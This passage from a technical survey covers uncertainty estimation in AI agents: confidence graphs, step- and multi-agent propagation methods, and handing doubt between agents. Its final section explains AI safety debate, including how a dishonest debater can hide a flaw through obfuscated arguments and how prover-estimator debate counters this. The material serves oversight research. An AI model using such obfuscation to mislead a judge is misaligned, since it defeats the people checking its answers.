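| Average product, Qwen | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Average product, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

With Qwen, the product corrects the model's overconfidence and almost exactly matches the success rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it overcorrects and falls below the success rate on all three benchmarks. On the office tasks, the shortfall is 0.24, as large as the whole calibration error.

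In Qwen's case, overconfidence about the leaves could cancel the error of treating them as independent. Suppose a task has six necessary conditions. Each holds in 70 per cent of runs, but they tend to hold or fail together, so all six hold in 39 per cent. A model that gives every leaf 0.85 is overconfident about each one, but the product is 0.38, which is almost right. Correcting the leaves to 0.70 would lower the product to 0.12 and make the root much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's average might be low for this reason, but its graphs might also have had more leaves, or its leaf scores might have been too pessimistic.

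However, Qwen's products also reflected which benchmarks were harder, which lowering every estimate by a fixed amount wouldn't do. When the prompt only suggested a split, Qwen gave most runs on every benchmark a confidence above 0.9, whereas its products averaged 0.70, 0.39 and 0.48, close to the true success rates, which it had not seen. Counting the ways a task can fail evidently carries some information about how often it does. The data fit a mixture of the two explanations, that the rule is sound for claims that must all hold and that Qwen's overconfidence happened to match the rule's errors.

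*Temperature scaling* is a further comparison, since it makes overconfident estimates less extreme without splitting the claim. King and colleagues fitted one temperature per method on the development set and measured the ECE on the benchmarks.

| Method (Qwen) | SWE-Bench Verified: before / after | EnterpriseOps-Gym: before / after | SkillsBench: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.16 | 0.41 / 0.14 |
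| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.06 |

On two benchmarks, correcting the probabilities with a single fitted temperature brought the error of direct answers almost as low as that of the uncorrected graphs. The gap between the methods shrank from 0.36 and 0.30 to 0.09 and 0.08. Part of this improvement is easy to achieve, because success rates on these benchmarks are fairly close to one half and strong flattening pushes every estimate towards 0.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents succeed more often, the correction made both methods worse. The graphs had lower error than direct answers throughout. Fitting a temperature also requires labelled runs, which a builder may not have.

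### Can the graphs tell good runs from bad?

To decide whether to accept a particular run, a person needs probabilities that rank good runs above bad ones, as well as being right on average. With Qwen, the graphs ranked runs about as well as direct answers on two benchmarks but clearly worse on SWE-Bench Verified, where the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57. King and colleagues also scored software repairs by two other agent systems. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.05 and the AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.61. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, the ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but the AUROC was only 0.54, compared with 0.64 for direct answers and 0.67 when the prompt suggested a split.

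GPT-5.6 Sol gave the opposite result. Its graphs ranked runs better than its direct answers did on all three benchmarks, and on the office tasks they raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.67. Its graphs were nonetheless worse calibrated than those of the other model, which gained nothing in ranking. A builder could in principle use GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking and correct its probabilities, which are too low, with a few labelled runs.

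King and colleagues also measure how useful the probabilities are for decisions. A user accepts a run if its confidence is at least some threshold t, gains 1 if the run was good and loses t / (1 − t) if it was bad. Averaged over all thresholds, a good run with confidence c scores c, and a bad one scores c + ln(1 − c). A bad run with confidence 0.95 therefore scores −2.05, while rejecting every run scores 0.

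A useful baseline is a forecaster that assigns every run a probability equal to its agent's average success rate. King and colleagues don't report this baseline, but its scores can be calculated from the success rates. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the decision score, for which higher is better.

| Method | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly, Qwen | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.47 / −0.57 | 0.41 / −0.33 |
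| Confidence Reasoning Graph, Qwen | 0.20 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.14 |
| The agent's average success rate, every time | 0.20 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.15 |

The graphs did far better than direct answers but no better overall than this constant forecaster, which cannot separate one run from another. The graphs needed no labels, while the constant forecaster requires known success rates. That is a substantial advantage in a new setting with no record of past runs. But if a company has already checked a few hundred runs by the same agent on similar tasks, the uncorrected Qwen graphs add very little to the average success rate when it decides whether to accept or reject work.

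### How good are the splits?

The product rule assumes that each parent is true exactly when all its children are. King and colleagues checked 300 graphs against this requirement, with three language models as judges. The children must be *sufficient*, meaning that together they guarantee the parent, and each must be *necessary*, meaning that the parent can't be true without it. A restatement of a claim has to imply the original and be implied by it, and no sibling should imply or contradict another.

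The table gives the average share of checks passed on the office tasks, as the range over the three judges.

| Check | Graphs by GPT-5.6 Sol | Graphs by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Each child is necessary | 0.65–0.80 | 0.42–0.64 |
| Restatement keeps the meaning | 0.37–0.74 | 0.14–0.48 |
| Siblings don't overlap or conflict | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |

The judges often disagreed, as the wide ranges show, so the figures are rough. But every judge found many conditions in Qwen's graphs that the task didn't require. On the software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's splits were nearly always sufficient, passing 0.92 to 0.99 of checks, while Qwen's passed 0.67 to 0.82.

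An unnecessary condition lowers the product and a missing one raises it, so these faults can also offset each other or offset errors in the leaves. This may be why the model with the worse splits had the better-calibrated roots. King and colleagues take the results as evidence that a useful estimate doesn't require a perfect split, which is true of these benchmarks. But using a better model for the splits, or correcting the leaves with labels, could remove an error that was offsetting another and make the root estimate worse, so a builder should measure the root again after each change.

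Overlap between siblings was rare on the office tasks in both sets of graphs. It therefore can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's products were so much lower than Qwen's there. (Claims can still be dependent without overlapping, for example when the agent misread one instruction that affects several of them.)

### What a person can inspect

Unlike a single stated probability, a graph gives a supervisor something to check. It lists the conditions, a score for each and the numbered steps behind each score. This can help a lot, as in the case of the rejected status, where the root scored 0.08 although the agent had succeeded.

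Without reviewing the whole run, a supervisor can follow the low-probability policy leaf to the step it cites, read on in the full record, and see that the agent then used a permitted status.

The scoring model may not have seen the correction. For each leaf, the method cuts the record after the last step that the leaf's evidence cites. If the rejected attempt was the last step cited for the policy leaf, the cut removed the correction. King and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened record can't recover evidence that the graph left out, and they attribute this error to how the graph was built rather than to the score. A builder could keep the whole record in each call, which would take more compute, or add a step that checks whether later events reverse an earlier one.

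Inspection works best for errors of this kind, because a low-scoring leaf attracts attention. The reverse error is harder to catch. If the model overlooks a failed step, or never lists the condition that the agent violated, every leaf can score above 0.9 and nothing in the graph shows where to look. Supervisors who open only low-scoring graphs would rescue some good runs but miss the bad ones that matter most. They would also need to check some high-scoring runs, and compare the list of conditions with the original task before looking at any scores. King and colleagues present two worked cases but no experiment with people, so it is unknown how often a reader of such a graph would find the mistake.

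## How is doubt carried through an agent's steps and between agents?

King and colleagues scored an agent's run after it had ended. During a run, the agent or its supervisor has to decide whether the next step can rely on the last one. A tree describes this situation only roughly, because each answer in a tree goes to one parent. An AI agent booking a minibus might look up hire firms, choose one, fill in a form and report back. At each step it can read everything that came before, so a wrong date in the first step can affect all the others. When several agents work together, one agent's message may go to three others, whose replies all go to a fifth agent.

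Later steps can also correct errors in earlier ones. If each of ten independent steps is right with probability 0.9, all ten are right with probability 0.35. But if the agent fixes half of its errors, the probability that no errors remain is 0.60. Some errors also don't matter, because nothing that follows depends on them.

As in a tree of subquestions, doubt is lost when an agent's step passes on only a best guess, which may be a search query, a filled-in form or a command. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent undecided between two queries and an agent sure of one can send the same query. They call this "confidence laundering" because a shaky decision looks sound once it is in a valid format. The next step may still detect that the search results are poor, but it can't recover the alternatives considered in the first step.

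Dependence between steps is a bigger problem for an agent than in a tree, because all the steps share a history. Accurate probabilities for single steps therefore don't guarantee an accurate probability for the run. Lin and colleagues found that, in runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a forecast based only on the current step number.

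### Following doubt through one run

The 2024 method SAUP (situation-awareness uncertainty propagation) combines the uncertainty of all the steps instead of using only the last. Its central idea, according to Zhang and colleagues, is "situational weights", which count some steps more than others. The weights depend on how far the agent's reasoning has drifted and how well it fits what the agent observes. Suppose four steps have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one has 0.9. A plain average gives 0.26, which hides the uncertain step. Giving that step four times the weight of each other step raises the average to 0.50. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) reports that SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20 per cent over methods that use only the final step.

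UProp (2025) separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. An identity from information theory shows what such a split means:

H(decision) = H(decision | history) + I(decision; history)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the decision depends on what came before. In the station example, bus X has probability 0.40 and bus Y has 0.60, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. Once the station is known, the bus is certain, so the first term on the right is 0 and all 0.97 bits are inherited. If one bus stopped at all three stations, the inherited term would also be 0, because doubt about the station would not affect the choice of bus. UProp estimates the inherited part by running the agent several times and comparing the paths it takes, which is slow. Like agreement among samples, its estimate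 measures consistency rather than correctness.

SAUP and UProp treat a run as a line of steps. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, instead draw links between the steps that bear on each other. Their method, RUPA, has seven kinds of link, for example from a step to an earlier one that it repeats, continues or responds to. Each link has a weight:

w = ρ × r × δ^(age − 1)

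Here ρ depends on the kind of link, r is the strength of this particular link, δ is a number below 1, and age is how many steps back the earlier step lies. The inherited uncertainty G is a weighted average over the linked steps:

G = Σ w × (P + Q) / Σ w

P is the uncertainty stored at the earlier step, and Q measures how much the current step differs from the original task. RUPA combines G with a fading average of all past uncertainty to get H, the uncertainty from the history. The score for the current step is λ₁U + λ₂H, where U is the step's own uncertainty and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights.

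For example, suppose the current step follows a step with an uncertainty of 0.1 and reuses a result from four steps back with an uncertainty of 0.9. With links of equal strength, δ = 0.9 and no drift from the task, G is 0.44. Without the link to the older step, it would be 0.1. But because G is an average, ten equally doubtful inputs don't make a step look any riskier than one.

Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six open models on customer-service tasks, command-line software tasks and general research questions. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the models.

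| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SAUP | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| UProp | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| TRACER, which looks for repetition and incoherence | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| RUPA | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

RUPA performed best with every model, by 0.02 to 0.05. UProp hardly improved on the probability of the text, which ignores uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. Ma and colleagues also report that RUPA detects failures earlier in a run and raises success rates when an agent uses it to choose among possible actions.

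Their reason for drawing links is less convincing than the results. They found that the riskiest steps in failed runs often repeated earlier ones or made no progress, but this analysis left out successful runs, which may also contain plenty of repetition. The main results also concern ranking and classification. RUPA's score is a weighted sum rather than a probability, so a builder would have to fit it to labelled runs before reading 0.3 as a 30 per cent risk.

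### Networks of agents

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, give a rule for agents that read messages from several others. The probability r that an agent's output is wrong is

r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π (1 − α_p × r_p)

where u is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own, r_p is the probability that message p is wrong, and α_p is the chance that the agent accepts the message if it is wrong. The agent is right only if it makes no mistake itself and accepts no wrong message. This is Pearl's noisy OR, with errors in place of causes. If every α is 1, it becomes the product rule.

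One example is a school maths problem about 36 penguins. A third swim away, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. The correct answer is 12. Four agents work on the problem in turn.

| Agent | Answer its output leads to | Own uncertainty | Acceptance of the previous message | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 12 | 0.15 | – | 0.15 |
| Critic | 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
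| Refiner | 16 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Solver | 16 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The critic suggests that the second "third" might mean a third of the remaining 24 penguins, but is very unsure. The refiner adopts the suggestion, and the solver receives what looks like an ordinary plan. The solver's figure alone implies a 10 per cent risk of error, but the rule gives 74 per cent because it includes the critic's doubt.

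To get α, the system asks each agent, after it has answered, how much it relied on each message. These reports were informative, since agents repeated the error in a wrong message 5 per cent of the time when they reported the least reliance on it and 97 per cent of the time when they reported the most.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on school maths, medical exam questions and programming, using four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They arranged the agents in a chain, as three specialists reporting to a summariser, or as a group of equals. Their baseline was the last agent's own confidence, either stated by the agent or calculated from token probabilities. Adding the rule raised the AUROC for the final answer in 67 of 72 comparisons. One of the largest gains was on medical questions answered by a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, where the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.60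 to 0.79.

In the same test, UProp scored 0.65 and took 11.3 seconds per question. The last agent's token probabilities scored 0.75 on their own and 0.84 with the rule, in 1.3 seconds. (Liu and colleagues had to write their own version of UProp, so the original might do better.)

Most of the gain seems to come from including the earlier agents' doubts at all. When Liu and colleagues set every α to 1, so that accepting and rejecting a message counted the same, AUROC fell by less than 0.02 in eight of nine comparisons. Several agents' opinions of one question may rank answers better than a single opinion, and a plain average of their confidence figures might do as well as the rule. The researchers compared the rule with the last agent alone and with two sampling methods, but not with a plain average.

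They report only measures of ranking, and there is good reason not to read the rule's output as a probability, because the rule treats incoming errors as independent. Suppose the first of four agents is wrong with probability 0.20, each later agent reads and accepts all earlier output, and nobody makes a new mistake. All four outputs are then right or wrong together, so the last is wrong with probability 0.20. The rule gives 0.59 because it counts the first agent's doubt again each time another agent repeats the claim.

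The rule also treats every message as part of the answer, although some messages may instead be evidence for the answer. In two of the three arrangements, several agents answer the same question. If three of them agree, each with a 20 per cent risk of error, and a fourth with a 10 per cent risk accepts all three answers, the rule gives a score of 0.54. Agreement among independent agents should lower the risk. The ranking can still be correct, because the score rises with each agent's doubt, but stopping work whenever the score passes 0.5 would mean stopping far too often.

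Measuring u is also a problem. It should be the agent's chance of making a new mistake, but the system asks the agent for its confidence after it has read the messages, so the rule may count doubt about a weak plan twice.

### What to hand over

SAUP, UProp and PropUQ-MAS calculate an uncertainty score from outside the agents, without changing their answers. For doubt to change an answer, the next agent has to receive the doubt in some form.

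In the station example, a single number would be "A, 0.40". The receiver learns that A is doubtful but can't work out that bus Y is better. An interval, such as 0.30 to 0.50, also shows how firm the estimate is, but the receiver still can't tell that Y is better. A list of the three stations with their probabilities is enough to choose Y, and to revise the choice if a timetable later rules out station C. A written account could add that the probabilities come from one vague message. A receiver that gets the same claim from two agents could then see that both had read that message, and avoid counting it twice.

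Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LProp* that passing only a score drops the alternatives a later agent needs to change the answer, while detailed descriptions grow longer at every step and take more computation to process. They instead pass a list of alternatives along with numbers taken from the model's internal activations.

1. The first agent, the source, reads evidence that the second agent will never see. It lists the possible answers with a probability for each. For each answer it also stores a vector, a row of 64 numbers condensed from the model's activations.
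2. The second agent, the receiver, gets the question, the list and the vectors. New evidence then arrives in stages.
3. At each stage, a small trained network updates the probability of every answer on the list:

   new probability ∝ [(1 − α) × old probability + α × probability from the new evidence] × e^ρ

4. The receiver picks the answer with the highest probability.

In this formula, α sets how much the receiver relies on the new evidence alone, and ρ raises or lowers each answer's weight separately. If α is 0 and ρ is the log probability of the new evidence given that answer, the update is Bayes' rule. LProp's network instead learns its values of ρ from labelled questions.

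In one case, the source put 0.92 on answer D to a statistics question and 0.05 on the correct answer, B. A worked derivation then raised B to 0.77, and a check of the derivation raised it to 0.87. Passing only the best guess would have sent just D. But LProp can only recover an answer on its list of candidates. For free-text questions, the list comes from four samples, and any answer missing from them is grouped under "other", which the receiver can't choose.

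Shi and colleagues tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on two sets of yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), multiple-choice maths from MMLU, and HotpotQA. LProp had the highest answer score and the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, ahead of SAUP, TRACER, UProp and AUQ, a method that keeps written confidence in memory. It also used the fewest tokens, on average 71 per cent fewer than UProp. LProp had an advantage in these comparisons because it was trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions from each set or a similar one. SAUP, TRACER and UProp don't revise answers, so the researchers added a final step to each in which the agent saw its uncertainty score and reconsidered its answer once.

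A second experiment, using Qwen3-8B, is more useful because it varies what the source passes on. The table shows how many final answers were correct.

| What the receiver gets | BoolQ (of 1,000) | StrategyQA (of 480) | MMLU maths (of 314) | HotpotQA (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes: the source's own answers | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Answers with probabilities | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
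| The same, with a simpler receiver of equal size | 819 | 334 | 276 | 247 |
| A 128-token summary of the source's evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Answers, probabilities and vectors | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

The full version did best on every set, but the results only partly support the argument about lost alternatives. Passing only probabilities fell furthest behind on BoolQ and StrategyQA, which ask yes-or-no questions. A single probability fully describes two possible answers, so no alternatives were lost there, but the receiver was missing the source's evidence. The summary and the vectors restore some of that evidence, so they improve more than the account of doubt. Bu and colleagues' pipelines lost accuracy for a similar reason, when later stages couldn't see the original problem.

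The receiver's design also affects accuracy. With the same probabilities, the simpler receiver got 38 more BoolQ questions right than the standard one, a larger gap than the 21 questions between it and the full version.

The short summary trailed the vectors by only 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and it was just 128 tokens long. The efficiency argument is about descriptions that grow over many steps, but on three of the four sets new evidence arrived in at most two stages. Any model can also read a summary, while LProp needs access to the internal activations and a network trained for the particular model. A person can read and check the summary too, which isn't possible with 64 numbers condensed from a model's activations.

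It is still unclear whether any of these handovers produces trustworthy probabilities. The tests of LProp measured answer quality and ranking. Shi and colleagues calculated Brier scores, where lower is better, for a related estimator that judges fixed answers, after correcting every method on labelled examples. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, the estimator scored 0.153, against 0.168 for the best rival. On StrategyQA the scores were almost the same, 0.1942 against 0.1946.

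### Confidence in the agent's own history

An agent can also pass doubt to its later steps by writing it down. Matsnev compares two versions of the same agent, both of which state their confidence and explain their concerns at each step. In the first version, the program discards these statements before the next step. In the second, called Uncertainty-Aware Memory, they stay in the history that the agent reads. The versions are otherwise identical, so comparing them tests whether keeping the doubt helps.

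The tasks took place in a simulated household and a simulated shop, and half of them left out something the agent needed to know. The agent could ask for clarification, and its F1 score rewarded asking when, and only when, something was missing. Matsnev tried a third version in which the agent gives one number for its confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the request seems. If the second number reaches a set threshold, the program makes the agent ask.

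Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1, the version with two numbers scored 73 per cent higher in the household setting than the version that kept no record of its earlier doubts, and 36 per cent higher than the version that kept one. If both percentages compare average scores, keeping the record raised the score by about 27 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that a model acts differently when its earlier doubts remain available to it, but it covers only the decision to ask a question.

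The further gain from using two numbers has two possible causes, which Matsnev's comparison doesn't separate. The first is that two numbers can distinguish a difficult choice from an incomplete request, such as "find me a shirt" with no size given. A single low confidence could mean either, but only an incomplete request calls for a question. The second is that the two-number version applies a fixed threshold instead of letting the model decide whether to ask.

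Written confidence worked less well in Shi and colleagues' tests of AUQ, which also makes the agent reconsider when its confidence is low. With Mistral-7B, AUQ's AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.42 on three of the four question sets, which is worse than guessing. With Qwen3-8B, it was between 0.59 and 0.70. An agent that reads its own misleading confidence figures at every step has no obvious way to detect the problem.

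### Does the receiver use the number properly?

A direct test would keep the answer and the evidence fixed, change only the stated probabilities, and see whether the receiver's conclusion changes as it should. In the station example, the receiver should switch from bus Y to bus X once the probability of station A exceeds one half. None of the agent experiments described here does this.

The closest evidence is mixed. In their paper on confidence laundering, Shi and colleagues found that, in every model they tried, agents were less overconfident when they received a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty. But the result would be the same if any warning, accurate or not, made the receiving agent more cautious. In a related test by King and colleagues, showing the model the finished graph barely improved its estimate.

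LProp's receiver uses the vectors it receives, but it can't detect when they are worthless. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random noise, 279 of the 480 final StrategyQA answers were correct, 34 fewer than the source had got right on its own.

If a program can do the arithmetic, it is safer to have the program combine the probabilities and give the model only the questions that need judgment. *BeamAggR* does this for trees. An agent in the middle of a long task rarely has such a neat list of possibilities, so it often has to interpret the doubt on its own.

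### When a score reaches a new reader

A number can also change its meaning as it passes from step to step. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether the travel budget policy allows an exception for a contractor's laptop. The search finds rules for employees but little about contractors, and the system records this poor coverage when deciding whether to search again. The model then drafts an answer, with some internal confidence in it.

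At first, only the model uses this confidence score for the draft. The surrounding program then uses the score to decide whether to send the draft, hold it back or pass the case to a human reviewer. The employee may later see it as a warning, and an auditor may find it in a log months afterward. Xia and colleagues recommend tracking five things at each transfer: what the score is about, what it is for, where it is available, whose doubt it expresses and who acts on it.

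Suppose the model's 0.9 is the probability that the draft matches the passages it was given. The employee could easily read it as a 90 per cent chance that the laptop is allowed, even though the passages don't cover contractors. The auditor could average a month of such scores and conclude that the assistant is reliable enough to keep using. The score could mislead both of them even if it were perfectly calibrated for whether drafts match the passages.

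The engineer with the pipe scan could misread the colleague's 70 per cent in the same way. Whoever passes on a score should therefore include a short statement of what it refers to and what it assumes, such as "0.9 that the draft matches these passages, if they are the relevant ones". The program should also keep the coverage record after the search and pass it on, because neither the reviewer nor the auditor can recover it from the confidence score.

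## Can probabilities protect the root from a subanswerer that wants to mislead?

All the errors so far have been accidental. A node was overconfident, a split left out a condition, or somebody misread a score. An AI system that gains from a wrong answer at the root can do more damage, because it can choose subquestions that make the error hard to find. Nobody has much reason to trust the probabilities it reports, either. (In Ought's 2019 design, one of the two experts whom the judge could ask for probabilities was trying to deceive the judge.)

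AI safety researchers have studied this problem mainly through *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue about an answer and a human judges. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into subclaims, and its opponent picks the one that looks false. The first debater then has to split that subclaim, and this repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program. It ends with the question of which version of a library the live system uses, which the judge can settle without reading the rest of the code.

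The debate follows a single path from the root to a leaf, which saves a lot of checking. But it works only if the opponent can tell which subclaim is false.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The claim would be true if no factor lay between 2 and the number's square root, so the debater cuts that range into ten parts and claims that each part contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, but neither knows which.

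An opponent that picks a part at random has a one in ten chance of choosing the false subclaim. The dishonest debater then cuts the chosen part into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the false subclaim every time is one in a million, and the remaining range is still far too large for a person to search. The opponent would have to factor the number to do better than chance.

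Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They give a two-part version of the number example but don't think it would defeat a real debate. The honest side could tell the judge that it would have noticed a mistake in a short proof that the test works, whereas nobody could be expected to notice a factor. Debates between people on physics questions worried them more, because they found no such difference there between honest and dishonest arguments. Even correct arguments ran to dozens of steps, and the judge often needed at least 99 per cent confidence in a single step to side with the honest debater.

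The trick also works without prime numbers. Suppose a debater defending a false claim F picks a claim A that both sides think has an even chance of being true, and offers two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, the second is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one subclaim is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each subclaim again using a new claim with even odds, giving four statements of which one is false, then eight, and so on.

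The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The judge then sees a long argument in which almost every step is correct. In an honest argument every step is correct, but the judge can't check them all, and in both cases the opponent can object that there is probably a mistake somewhere but that it can't say where.

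### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's job in their protocol, *prover-estimator debate*. One model, the *prover*, still splits claims into subclaims. The opponent, called the *estimator*, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue and earns rewards by finding errors in the estimator's probabilities.

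1. The prover answers the original question yes or no. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability then picks yes or no, and the prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability p for the current claim is too low (s = 1), about right (s = 0) or too high (s = −1). It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
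3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims.
4. The program draws one combination from this distribution and works out whether the current claim would be true (m = 1) or false (m = 0). The prover earns s × (m − p), multiplied by the stake for the round, and the estimator loses the same amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim. The probability that the joint distribution gives it becomes the new p, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
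6. At a leaf, a human judgement decides m instead of the random draw. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the human to judge, so the prover can't adapt that evidence to the path the debate took.

The stake is multiplied by a fixed factor ρ each round and reaches 1 at the human judgement. In a tree with d levels of splitting, the first round has a stake of 1/ρ^d, and the starting reward is 1/ρ^(d+1).

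In most of the trees described earlier, a formula calculated the parent's probability from the children's, so the two always agreed. Here the estimator assigns them separately, and the prover is rewarded for predicting the gap between them. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.3, the prover predicts that this is too low, and the estimator's distribution over the subclaims then implies 0.8. The prover gains an expected 0.5 times the stake. If it had predicted "too high", it would have lost the same amount on average.

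### One wrong step in a thousand

Suppose a dishonest prover offers a 1,000-step argument whose conclusion depends on every step being right. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither model can tell which. The prover splits the argument into ten groups of 100 steps, then splits one of those groups into ten groups of 10, then splits one of the smaller groups into single steps. The estimator can tell from another source that the conclusion is false, as the debaters could with the large number, so it first gives the conclusion a probability of 0.

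At the first split, the estimator puts a probability of 0.1 on each of the ten combinations in which exactly one group contains the mistake. Each group then has a 1/q chance of being false, with q = 10, and a 0.9 chance of being sound. The probability that *all* the groups are sound is 0, which agrees with the estimator's first figure. If the estimator had treated the groups as independent, their probabilities would have implied 0.35 for the conclusion, and the prover could have earned a reward by saying that 0 was too low.

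At the next split, each group of 10 steps gets 0.99, and the probability that all ten groups are sound is 0.90, the same as for the larger group they came from. At the last split, each single step gets 0.999.

A human then checks the step the prover chose. If the prover says that 0.999 is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of 0. Saying "too high" also averages 0. The prover gets no starting reward because the draw always goes against its answer. In an ordinary recursive debate, by contrast, an opponent choosing at random would miss the wrong step and lose to the dishonest side 999 times out of 1,000.

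The estimator never found the mistake. It only had to spread its doubt so that the prover couldn't say where the doubt was misplaced.

### What the two guarantees promise

The main theorem has two parts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call completeness and soundness. Let V be the prover's total reward.

Completeness protects an honest prover. If the prover can answer every subquestion in its tree correctly, and its splits are *stable* with constant ρ (defined below), it has a strategy that earns

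E[V] ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

where E is the average over the random draws. This holds whatever the estimator does and however much computation it uses.

Soundness protects against a dishonest prover. For every prover, there is an estimator of limited size such that

E[V] ≤ P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where the average is now also over the questions, and η (eta) is a margin that shrinks as the estimator grows. A prover that always gives wrong answers earns at most η. If η is much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), giving the right answer pays better. Soundness doesn't require the splits to be stable, or even that either model can answer the subquestions.

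Completeness depends on the growing stakes. Suppose ρ is 4, and a dishonest estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. It can avoid an inconsistency in this round by making its probabilities for the subclaims too low as well. But stability means that the parent's error can be at most four times the largest subclaim error, so at least one subclaim must be off by 0.2 or more. The honest prover picks that one. The error may now be only a quarter as large, but the stake is four times as large, so the prover has lost nothing by waiting. The estimator can keep putting off the loss this way until the human judgement ends the sequence. The rewards from one round to the next cancel, leaving the estimator's original error times the first stake, which is more than the prover lost from its starting reward.

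Soundness depends on a different idea. Every reward depends on something the prover works out, namely a direction and a choice of subclaim. We can think of each such calculation as a test f, which gives a number based on the question, the estimator's distribution and a set of answers to the subclaims. The estimator is *indistinguishable from the truth* to the prover if, for every test that the prover could carry out,

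|average of f on the true answers − average of f on answers drawn from the estimator's distribution| < δ

The prover can then gain at most 2δ per round on average, however it chooses.

The estimator has to be right on average within every group of cases that the prover can pick out, which is a stronger requirement than calibration. The earlier model that gave 0.7 to every leaf, easy (90 per cent right) or hard (50 per cent), was calibrated overall. But a prover that can tell easy leaves from hard ones will answer "too low" on the easy ones and "too high" on the hard ones, gaining 0.2 on average each time. The estimator doesn't have to account for differences that the prover can't detect, so it can handle subclaims that neither model can answer.

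The proof constructs the estimator by repeated correction. It starts with equal probabilities for all combinations. If some test still distinguishes the estimator's answers from the true ones, the procedure uses that test to adjust the probabilities, then repeats. A standard result on gradient descent limits the number of corrections, so the finished estimator isn't too large. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find one some other way.

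The guarantee also depends on the prover committing to a strategy before the estimator adapts to it, because the proof builds the estimator for one particular prover. Game theorists call a stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at every such equilibrium, even an approximate one, the prover is right on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions. For ε = 0.01, that is more than 95 per cent. But the conditions are demanding, since with ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the prover must have an argument it can answer for all but about 1 in 25,600 questions, and a stable argument for all but about the same fraction.

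Soundness is an average over many questions, so it doesn't mean a judge can trust the result of one debate. A dishonest prover will sometimes win by luck. The protocol is meant to reward honesty during training, and any trust in a particular answer at the root has to come from knowing that the training worked.

### How much can small doubts change the parent?

A split is stable with constant ρ if, for every ε, any distribution that assigns probability at most ε to the wrong truth value for each subclaim also assigns probability at most ρ × ε to the wrong truth value for the parent. The subclaims may depend on one another in any way. The lower ρ is, the less damage an estimator can do by doubting every subclaim a little.

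Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 200 of 300 studies are favourable. To remove the majority, an estimator has to doubt 50 of the favourable ones. Its error is least visible if it chooses those 50 at random, because it is then wrong about each favourable study with a probability of only 50 / 200 = 0.25. The majority still disappears every time, so it is wrong about the overall claim with probability 1. That is 4 times 0.25, so the constant is 4.

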